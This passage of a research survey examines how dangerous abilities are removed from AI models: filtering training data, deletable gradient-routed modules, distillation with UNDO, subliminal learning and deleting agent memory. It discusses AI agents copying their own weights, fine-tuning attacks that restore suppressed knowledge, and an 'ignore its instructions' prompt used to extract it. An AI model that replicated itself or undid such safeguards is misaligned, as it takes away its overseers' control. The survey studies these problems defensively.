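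A plausible explanation is that a model gets better at predicting medical prose as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style, while answering a medical question requires knowing a specific fact. The unfiltered model had also learned its medicine from web pages, so a little training on real papers could make up for much of what filtering removed. Models can also do well on the protein tests by learning general patterns, which may be why the protein models recovered so fully. This is conjecture, because none of these studies gave language and protein models matched tests.

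Access to data, another proposed explanation, can't account for the difference between the experiments, because in both the researchers already had the data and didn't count its cost. It could matter a lot to a real attacker, though. Viral sequences are mostly public and already sorted by family, but for hazardous biology in prose, O'Brien and colleagues believe that collecting good training texts may become the main obstacle. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make.

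It is also unclear how much training would restore the missing capability in much larger models. In the protein study, bigger models needed more training to restore it, even as a share of their original training. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this share fell with size in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens than their smaller ones, even in absolute terms.

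Their own method adds a second defence to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes some of the removed medical texts less probable. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of training to catch up, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still very little.

### Labelling errors

A filter can miss hazardous texts or remove harmless ones. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist mostly made the second mistake. It caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in its tests, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which are common in ordinary medicine. Even the version with the classifier removed documents that the classifier gave a low hazard score. When the researchers had the classifier remove only documents scoring above 0.5, it took out 0.94%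 of the main training data, about a ninth of what the blocklist had removed.

If a training set held a million hazardous documents, a filter that misses 2% of them would let 20,000 through, and a capable model might learn a fair amount from those.

A classifier that scores well doesn't always make a good filter either. Chen and colleagues tried adding Sonnet, their most accurate classifier, as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the filtered data answered slightly more weapons questions correctly than one trained with no filtering. They suspect the problem was the test documents, which language models had written as answers to exam questions and which don't look like real web pages. The problem only showed up when they trained a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

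Filtering whole documents may also be too coarse. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Removing every such page would waste a lot of English. They trained a classifier to judge each token in context, so that "virus" could count as medical in one sentence and as computing in another. During training, they replaced each medical token with a blank.

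For their largest model, this reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model would reach with 1/7,000 of the training computation. Removing whole documents reduced it only to the level reached with about 1/30. Knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, fell slightly. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text, though it then removes more harmless text too.

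A classifier flags texts that contain the forbidden knowledge, so at any setting it can miss texts that teach an ability without containing that knowledge. Rathi and Radford accept this limit, though filtering by content worked well as an approximation in their medical experiments.

### The cost of starting again

Filtering adds little to the computing needed to train a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The main expense is training. At the prices that Maiwald and colleagues use, training one of these models would cost roughly 100,000 dollars, compared with about 50 dollars for an attack on it. Commercial models take far more computing to train, so a developer can't retrain one whenever someone notices a topic the filter missed.

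Filtering also cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that wants one version for vetted biologists and another for the public would have to train two models, which is partly why removable modules have attracted interest as a cheaper substitute.

Showing that a filter worked also adds to the cost, because it requires an unfiltered model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained one. Auditors can search the training data for texts that shouldn't be there, which is much easier than searching weights. That search isn't enough on its own, because a model can infer part of what its developers left out, as the Evo 2 results show.

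### Abilities made of ordinary skills

These experiments all concern subjects with their own literature, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is why filtering worked for them. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. The researchers don't expect filtering to work as well for tendencies such as toxicity, where it has sometimes left models easier to jailbreak. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the results.

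Self-replication fits neither description. It is a capability, but most of the skills it requires are ordinary system administration, which models learn from an enormous number of manuals, forum posts and code examples. Removing all of this material would leave a model nearly useless for computing work, and removing only some would probably achieve little, because the rest teaches much the same things. Marosi and Antal's chess models, for example, never saw a king in check during training but still handled many such positions.

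A narrower filter could target writing about how AI systems copy themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest similarly filtering out research papers that describe how a model could deceive people or sabotage their work. In the Fudan experiments, one agent repeatedly failed because it didn't account for a copy needing a running language model, and a filtered model might make that mistake more often. But models also learn how to help customers install AI software from the guides that explain this. An agent with web access could look up the missing information, just as the filtered biology models used the abstracts they were given.

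None of the three main experiments tested an agent, so the evidence on this point is indirect. The best target for filtering is probably the skill of breaking into computers, which has a specialised literature, although defenders need much of that literature too. Filtering it out would affect only agents that have to break into computers.

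## Networks built with removable modules

Gradient routing needs only one training run to produce all versions of a model, while data filtering needs a separate run for each. The network still learns from the dangerous texts, but most of what it learns from them goes into a designated group of weights, called a module, which the developer can delete afterwards. Before training starts, the developer chooses where this knowledge should go, whereas researchers who prune an ordinary network have to search for the relevant neurons.

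### Gradients and masks

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction was, and the gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight got slightly larger. During training, the program moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 0.4 becomes 0.46. Gradient routing adds a factor, the mask, which can differ for each text and each weight:

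new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

If the mask is 1, training updates the weight as usual. If the mask is 0, the weight stays at 0.50 and stores nothing from the text, even though it was used in the prediction.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they labelled a single word, "California", and let it train only the weights in the middle layers that write to one position in the model's residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that position, apart from forms of "California" itself, included Oregon, Texas, Arizona and Sacramento. They call this spread to related, unlabelled words absorption. They think that once part of a network specialises in the labelled texts, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled ones. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they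 learn less about the subject.

Absorption is a possible advantage of routing over using the same labels to filter the data. A model learns normally from whatever a filter misses, but a module may absorb some of it. Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, trying to remove the ones about forests. Whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels, routing removed more than filtering did. With complete labels, filtering held up best against retraining, and routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for the general damage it had caused.

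That damage was considerable in their largest test, a model with 0.7 billion weights in which they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the module initially raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and retrained it on two hazardous texts. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The knowledge had evidently collected in the module to some extent, but retraining on two texts is a very mild test of relearning.

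### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which does less damage. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. It works as follows:

1. In every layer, the developer reserves a few parts for the module. Here these were 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
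2. A classifier sorts the texts. It labelled 3.7% of Wikipedia as biology. A tenth of the rest served as confirmed general text, and the remainder counted as unlabelled.
3. On a biology text, the whole network makes the prediction, but the program sets the gradients of all the general weights to zero, so only the module learns.
4. On a confirmed general text, the program switches the module off during the prediction, so the general weights learn to work without it.
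5. On an unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.
6. After training, the developer sets every weight in the module to zero.

The fourth step prepares the network for the deletion. The third step is stricter than in the original method, which blocked gradients partway through the network. Blocking them there disturbed the training of other weights and still let some general weights learn from the forbidden texts.

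Wikipedia's labels are imperfect, since an article on medicine may explain a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed only biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each final loss into a compute penalty, meaning how much less training an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

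| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept far more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did, but its general knowledge was equivalent to that of a model with 5% less training. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they spent the freed training time on more general text.

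In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed seven times as many, 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained with strict filtering. The model trained with the biology filter needed 325 steps. The whole dataset contains about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject. Because it relearned about as slowly as the filtered models, which serve as the reference, the result counts as removal rather than suppression, at least for these small models.

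SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge could have slowed its relearning of biology. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. In this comparison, the SGTM model at first relearned biology faster than the model trained with the biology filter, before the two converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that part of the removal was superficial.

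The module also held less biology than one might expect. The model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion, so most of the effect came from the model never learning the subject well. That is fine for a developer who only wants the knowledge gone, but useless for one who wants to offer it to virologists. A looser version let more of the shared weights learn from biology. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

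### Knowledge that settles outside the module

Dangerous knowledge can also end up in the general weights, where deleting the module doesn't touch it. Shilov and colleagues call this leakage, and they measured it with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to delete. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories, so that these trained the whole network. Separately, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish text it takes to reach any given loss. Then

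leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the model after deletion) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed model's training)

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the routed model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 such tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns in full from every text the filter misses. In the largest model tested, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

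These figures may be too favourable. Deleting part of a network can make it assign Spanish words lower probabilities than its remaining knowledge justifies, which raises the loss and makes the leakage look smaller. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a short calibration in their main results, but not in the leakage measurements. They also withheld the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous paragraph in an otherwise ordinary manual. And Spanish is easy to isolate, since most of its words don't appear in English.

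### GRAM and its sixteen configurations

SGTM produces one model with the module and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several modules that a developer can switch on and off separately. The research took place at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and the method is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group per dual-use subject, meaning a subject with both beneficial and harmful uses. The output of a layer's neurons becomes

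h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m₅·E₅(h_in)

where h_in is what the layer receives, E₁ is the general group, which is always on, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

The most realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the general group.

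Suppose a model has only three weights: g in the general group, v in the virology module and c in the cyber module. The learning rate is 0.1. The model first trains on a paper about herpes viruses. The program switches on the virology module, so g and v make the prediction together. Their gradients are 0.4 and −0.6, but the program freezes g, so only v changes. The model then trains on an article about bridges, which uses only g and gives it a gradient of 0.2. After training, the developer deletes the virology module.

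| Stage | g | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After the herpes paper | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| After the article on bridges | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| After deletion | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |

The model now predicts the article on bridges exactly as it did before the deletion, but it has to predict the herpes paper with general weights that never learned from it.

The separation was less clean in the actual experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text, but training for the 800-million-weight model froze them only about half the time. In the other half, the herpes paper would also have moved g to 0.46, and deleting v wouldn't have reversed that. For about a fifth of the general text, a randomly chosen module was also switched on and trained, so that having a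 module on wouldn't disrupt unrelated work.

Roland and colleagues tested how often to freeze the general weights in a small model trained on children's stories, with topics such as aliens standing in for dangerous subjects. They scored models by compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When they always froze the general weights, the deleted topics scored 0.69, but the topics they wanted to keep scored only 0.88. Never freezing them raised the kept topics to 1.04 but also raised the deleted ones to 0.89, and a little fine-tuning brought the deleted ones back to 0.97, so the module was isolating hardly anything.

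### Comparison with filtering

The main story experiment froze the general weights 70% of the time. These were the compute ratios for GRAM, for filtering and for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forgotten topics:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
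| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results here are nearly the same as filtering's. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because children's stories are very similar whatever their topic. The 800-million-weight models showed the same pattern on real dual-use subjects. GRAM produced all five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

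The fine-tuning was light, though, using about half a million tokens per subject for the 800-million-weight models, or 1.3% of the module's training text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker would partly restore the knowledge, as with filtering.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a general model without any dual-use text, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA add-on for each subject. This helps verification, because text that never trained the general weights can't leak into them. GRAM did better in two situations. With all four modules on, its virology score held steady, while the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another. When half of the training text had no labels, deleted subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM but 0.85 with either LoRA or filtering.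 The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get that second result, and they don't yet know why GRAM has either advantage.

Roland and colleagues also compared the methods at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With the module off, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on virology. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from virology papers, while large ones learn more of the virology itself. They acknowledge, however, that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

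Larger models also recovered less when fine-tuned on virology, and Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder with size. That partly follows from the design of the test. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, while the training data grew with model size. The attacker's share of the virology text works out at about 22% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A test that kept this share constant would better show whether size helps.

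Anthropic states that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of leading commercial models. It also says it has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and isn't sure it ever will. All the scores measure next-word prediction rather than performance on real tasks. That could matter a lot, since Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered their prediction of medical prose after very little training. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

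### Deleted or only switched off

An auditor can confirm that a module is gone by checking that all its weights are zero. This check is impossible when knowledge is spread across an ordinary network. Some of the module's knowledge may still have leaked into the rest of the network, so the developer also needs to run a relearning test.

A company that serves several configurations from one model keeps all the modules in the stored file and uses ordinary software to choose which ones run for each customer. A thief who copied the file would get every module, and so would an agent that copied its own weights. Before publishing the model for download, the developer would have to erase the dangerous modules from the file.

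The same problem is worse in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which assigns each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. To unlearn an article, the operator stops using its combination and leaves all the weights unchanged. This makes it easy to remove one source among many, but someone who has the weights and knows how the combinations are generated could presumably reactivate the article's combination.

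### What a replication module would contain

None of these experiments tried to isolate self-replication. GRAM's cyber module probably comes closest, because its training papers covered operating systems and networking as well as security. But the general data contained 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the module was trained on. Deleting the module might weaken a model's knowledge of security research, but would probably leave most of what it needs to install software and start a server.

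The labels were also easy to obtain, since Roland and colleagues sorted text by source, such as a research archive's category or a programming language. A developer could similarly label both papers on self-copying agents and programs written to move a model's weights between machines. Guides to installing AI software are as hard to label as they are to filter, because customers need them too.

Absorption might not help here. If a replication module absorbed similar unlabelled text, as the California position absorbed Texas, it could also absorb ordinary server administration skills, and deleting the module would damage them. If it didn't absorb those skills, they would stay in the general weights, available for replication. Cloud and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that routing could in principle isolate a smaller part of an entangled ability than a filter can, though they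 accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others.

Labelling what an agent does may be easier than labelling what it reads. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, only one of which was wanted, and routed the updates from each kind of success to a separate module. Using only the module for the wanted kind, the agent headed for those squares. With labels for 5% of the squares, it did about as well as other methods with 30%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models. When the training program detects unwanted behaviour, it freezes the part of the model to be kept and doubles the update to the part to be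 deleted.

A developer could treat a training run in which an agent copied its own weights as unwanted behaviour of this kind. Such a run is easier to recognise than a text that might teach replication. But the module would learn only from runs in which the agent copied itself, and the agent uses most of the same commands to move a customer's database. Deleting the module might therefore remove the tendency to replicate but leave the capability. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring when a module becomes active, as a sign that the model is using the ability. For replication, this monitoring may be more realistic than deletion, provided the agent is still running on the developer's machines.

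When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge. The reply was that this takes extra computation, and that the developer of a closed model can monitor the texts it is given. Neither the extra computation nor the monitoring offers much protection against an agent that already runs on a copy of its own weights, since the developer can't see what that copy reads.

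## Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

A developer has to plan data filtering or removable modules before training starts. If a finished model already has the dangerous ability, the developer can suppress it with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a second network, the student, to imitate the suppressed model, the teacher. Researchers call this distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their large models. The developer hopes the student will learn the teacher's outward behavior without the suppressed ability that remains in the teacher's weights.

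### Two students of one teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and eight colleagues began with an idealised case, in which the teacher model had never been trained on Korean, the capability to be removed. They trained one small language model (about 100 million weights) on English and another on English and Korean. They then used the English-only model as the teacher for two students. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. They trained both students on English and Korean text until their predictions matched the teacher's, including its poor predictions for Korean.

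Training minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL = Σ p_teacher(x) · ln(p_teacher(x) / p_student(x))

The sum runs over every possible next token x. With only two tokens, if the teacher gave each a probability of 0.5 and the student gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0.51. Identical predictions give a divergence of zero, and both students came close to that.

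The researchers then fine-tuned both students on Korean. The student that started from bilingual weights regained the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher, which had never trained on Korean. The researchers saw the same pattern in a model with 300 million weights that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

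The two students made nearly the same predictions, but one had lost its Korean and the other had only stopped showing it. Any check that compares only outputs would pass both. Such checks include Forget Quality, which is the TOFU benchmark's measure, and the formal criterion for approximate unlearning if the tester measures distance by behaviour. The bilingual weights probably still encoded Korean words and grammar, so fine-tuning only had to reconnect them to the output. The students' predictions didn't match perfectly, so a tester might have been able to tell them apart with an unusual prompt, but would first have had to find one.

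### Suppressing first, then copying

Developers rarely have a teacher model that never learned the dangerous material, and if they had one, they could release it directly. Lee's group therefore made teachers by unlearning, using MaxEnt, RMU, or gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, roughly what a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss on English hardly changed (4.94 to 4.99).

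The researchers then trained students from random weights on each teacher's predictions. When fine-tuned, the unlearned teachers quickly relearned the lost ability, while the students generally took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This fine-tuning attack was fairly demanding, because the researchers tried ten learning rates for each model and reported the best result at every point.

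This approach needs far fewer labels than filtering. Only the unlearning step uses labelled text, which made up less than 0.01% of the training data in these experiments. The student can then train on the full unlabelled mixture, including the Korean text, because it can learn almost no Korean from the teacher's predictions.

### UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. The researchers' cheaper version, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

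1. The developer suppresses the ability with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. The developer makes a copy of the teacher and damages all of its weights. This copy is the student.
3. The student trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The formula for the damage is

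θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where θ_suppressed stands for the teacher's weights and N for random numbers of the kind that developers use to start a new network. α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weights to give up, while β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws the random number 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the teacher remains and the student starts from scratch. Most of the effect came from α, and merely shrinking the weights, with no noise at all, could also work.

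To measure what the damage achieved, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material and compared the scores:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is the score on the forgotten ability after relearning. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 80%, a model trained on filtered data reaches 50%, and the UNDO model reaches 65%. The UNDO model's robustness is then (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5, halfway between plain unlearning and filtering.

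More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with damage, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the gain was small until α reached about 0.55. Halfway robustness took about 30% of the training needed for a new filtered model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the computation.

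These savings are smaller than they look. UNDO's computation comes on top of training the original model, whereas a developer who filters from the start trains only once. The researchers also measured the savings in training steps, but each distillation step requires running the teacher as well as training the student, which adds about a third to the computation if the two are the same size. If the steps are otherwise alike, 60–80% of the steps takes about 80–107% of the computation. The main advantages over filtering may then be the labels and the chance to check the teacher's behaviour before training the copy.

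### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The researchers also tried UNDO on WMDP's biology and cyber questions, using Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They then tried to make the model relearn the material in seven ways, varying the texts, their format and length, and whether they slightly damaged the weights first. UNDO made the model slower to relearn both subjects.

UNDO also reduced the model's general ability. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, but its score fell to 49% after UNDO with α = 0.25 and to 37% with α = 0.35. At α = 0.6, which had worked well in the small models, it scored 25%, the same as random guessing. Other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability on this test, so UNDO didn't have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

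The researchers attribute the poor result to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had trained Gemma on. At α = 0.6, the small language model had needed about 35% of its original training data. The same share of Gemma's data would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They expect AI companies to have the computing power and original data to distill on enough tokens. That seems plausible, but because this experiment used so few, it provides little evidence about how well the full version of UNDO works.

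Companies that already distil their models could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost. But they usually distil to get a smaller model and accept that it will be somewhat weaker. A developer who wants to remove only one ability needs a student about as capable as the teacher. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* warns that this harder case may require a "potentially huge" number of examples demonstrating the abilities to keep. The student would probably lose the most ability on agentic tasks, because a demonstration of a long task with tools costs much more to produce than a page of text.

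Lee has since become pessimistic about finding a general way to unlearn abilities with little compute. He thinks that removing an ability robustly means rebuilding much of the structure that supports it, which takes more compute the more there is to rebuild. He suspects that no algorithm will avoid this, and that enough damage is necessary for removal but doesn't guarantee it. He admits he has no formal argument. Deeb and Roger's corrected birthday experiment, in which ordinary unlearning did seem to remove facts that the model had learned late, suggests at least some exceptions. His view fits the evidence so far for abilities that a model acquired throughout its main training.

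Nobody seems to have published a new test of UNDO in 2026, but related work includes *DUET* (2026), which uses a teacher that suppresses knowledge of Harry Potter only because a prompt tells it to. Telling the teacher to ignore its instructions raised its score on questions about the suppressed knowledge from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unmodified model's 40.0. The same instruction raised the student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student resists this prompt much better than the teacher, but without a relearning test it is unclear whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed more effectively.

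*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) comes closer to the two-student experiment. Its teacher is one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which trained on filtered biology data, and its student is Zephyr-7B, which already has biology knowledge. Like the student that started from bilingual weights, Zephyr-7B should therefore keep what it had. The study tests this by fine-tuning the student on school mathematics, which can expose barely hidden knowledge, but retraining on biology would be a harder test.

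### What the teacher's predictions reveal

The student can lack a capability only to the extent that the teacher appears to lack it. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU got accuracy on multiplication and division below 10% only at settings that also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 62% or less. RMU suppressed multiplication and division poorly, and the student that copied the RMU model relearned them quickly.

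A teacher's predictions can also leak information when the text is harmless. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a company has a data centre in Lyon, but keeps a training sentence about the company's other data centre, in Porto. Just before the city's name, the teacher may give Porto a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.3. While a model trained on the sentence itself would learn only about Porto, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns about Lyon.

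Lee's group saw signs of this with children's stories. They made a small teacher unlearn stories about trees, then distilled it into a student. The student still relearned the topic easily. In a similar preliminary experiment, removing the forbidden stories from the distillation data didn't help, because the teacher's predictions on the remaining stories were enough to make relearning easy. Removing the forbidden data did help with English and Korean, presumably because the two languages have so little in common.

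Self-replication is more like the children's stories than like Korean. A developer could train a teacher model to fail or refuse when asked to copy itself, which is easier than finding every text it learned to do so from. But the student would still learn the ordinary system administration that replication draws on, unless the teacher were also bad at it. The developer therefore still has to decide which skills to suppress before distillation makes the suppression last.

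### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed to the student when the teacher generated code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

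The effect depends on teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about this, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. On any given text, their outputs differ by about J·d, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by η·Jᵀ·J·d. The part of this change that points along d is proportional to

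d · (η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·‖J·d‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst not away from them. If the two networks started from different random numbers, d isn't small and the argument fails.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B it was strongest when LoRA trained a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the prompt: one student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but the latter figure fell to 12.9% when the test prompt left out the standard opening instructions used in training. The paper's title is too strong, though, because Cloud and colleagues also got a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits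 by imitating a teacher on other images. LoRA can hardly explain a result in such a small network.

Subliminal learning is little threat if the student starts from random weights, because the student then shares no starting point with the teacher. The risk is greater with UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of the teacher. In the Gemma experiment, which used α = 0.25 and no noise, each of the student's weights started at three-quarters of the teacher's value. Training that moves the student back towards the teacher's weights could also move it back towards the suppressed ability. Nief and colleagues' results are only partly reassuring, because their students trained on 10,000 lists of numbers, while an UNDO student trains on the teacher's full probabilities for hundreds of millions of tokens or more.

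The relearning tests would still have detected an ability that returned in this way, because the student would have relearned it faster. They would not detect other traits, such as a hidden preference or a concealed goal. Lee speculates that copying a deceptive model into a fresh network might not transfer the deception, since the student would learn only the behaviour that the teacher displays. Nobody has tested this, and the argument depends on the student starting as a fresh network, so it gives less reason to trust UNDO at low values of α.

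## Deleting an agent's stored memory

All the methods so far change a model's weights, but an agent whose model has lost an ability may still have instructions for it in its notes. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, a small model's success rate nearly doubled once it could read what earlier instances had written, even though its weights stayed the same. One big advantage of deleting from memory is that developers can very easily make the reference standard, an agent that never had the notes, by starting the same model with an empty memory.

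### Where an agent keeps information

The current context holds the instructions, conversation and command output that the model is working from. The scaffold reassembles this text for every call to the model, so leaving a sentence out of the next call deletes it from the context. The operator can check the deletion by saving the complete input and searching it. The model's later remarks about the sentence may still be there. Servers also often keep numbers they calculated from an earlier input to save time, so the operator has to discard those too.

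Note files are ordinary files, so deleting one usually removes only its name from the folder. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The agent's normal commands can no longer read them, but recovery software sometimes can. An operator who encrypts the files can destroy the key instead, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once.

A searchable database splits notes into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "server crashed" can find a note about an outage. The operator has to delete the passage, the embedding and the entry in the search index. Many databases only mark a record as deleted at first and erase it during later maintenance, so the operator should look up the record by its identifier after maintenance has run. Searching for the topic is a weaker check, because a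 search that returns only the ten closest passages can miss one that is still stored.

Logs record what the agent did, and companies often deliberately make them hard to alter because investigators rely on them. It usually makes more sense to block the agent's access to the logs and let them expire than to delete them.

Caches are temporary copies that make a system faster, and an operator can normally clear them. Removing one record from a backup, however, is often impractical, so operators wait for the backup to expire and keep a list of deletions to repeat if anyone restores it. They can test this by restoring a backup on an isolated machine.

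Developers also reuse agents' transcripts to train later models. They can delete a transcript like any other file before training on it, but afterwards they need unlearning to remove its influence from the weights. Cutting only the offending sentences from a transcript may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated text that a related model wrote.

### Exact checks and unknown copies

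For a known store, the right result is easy to write down. If S is the set of records and x is the one to delete, the store should afterwards be

S′ = S \ {x}

which means S without x. If there were 5,000 notes, the operator should find the other 4,999 unchanged and nothing else. A computer can compare them byte by byte. This is the same criterion as exact unlearning, except that nobody has to train a reference model or compare distributions. It covers only the record itself, not summaries or other text derived from it.

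An unknown copy is different because the operator has no list of places to check. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a copy exists somewhere outside the known stores, and a search would find such a copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists is still

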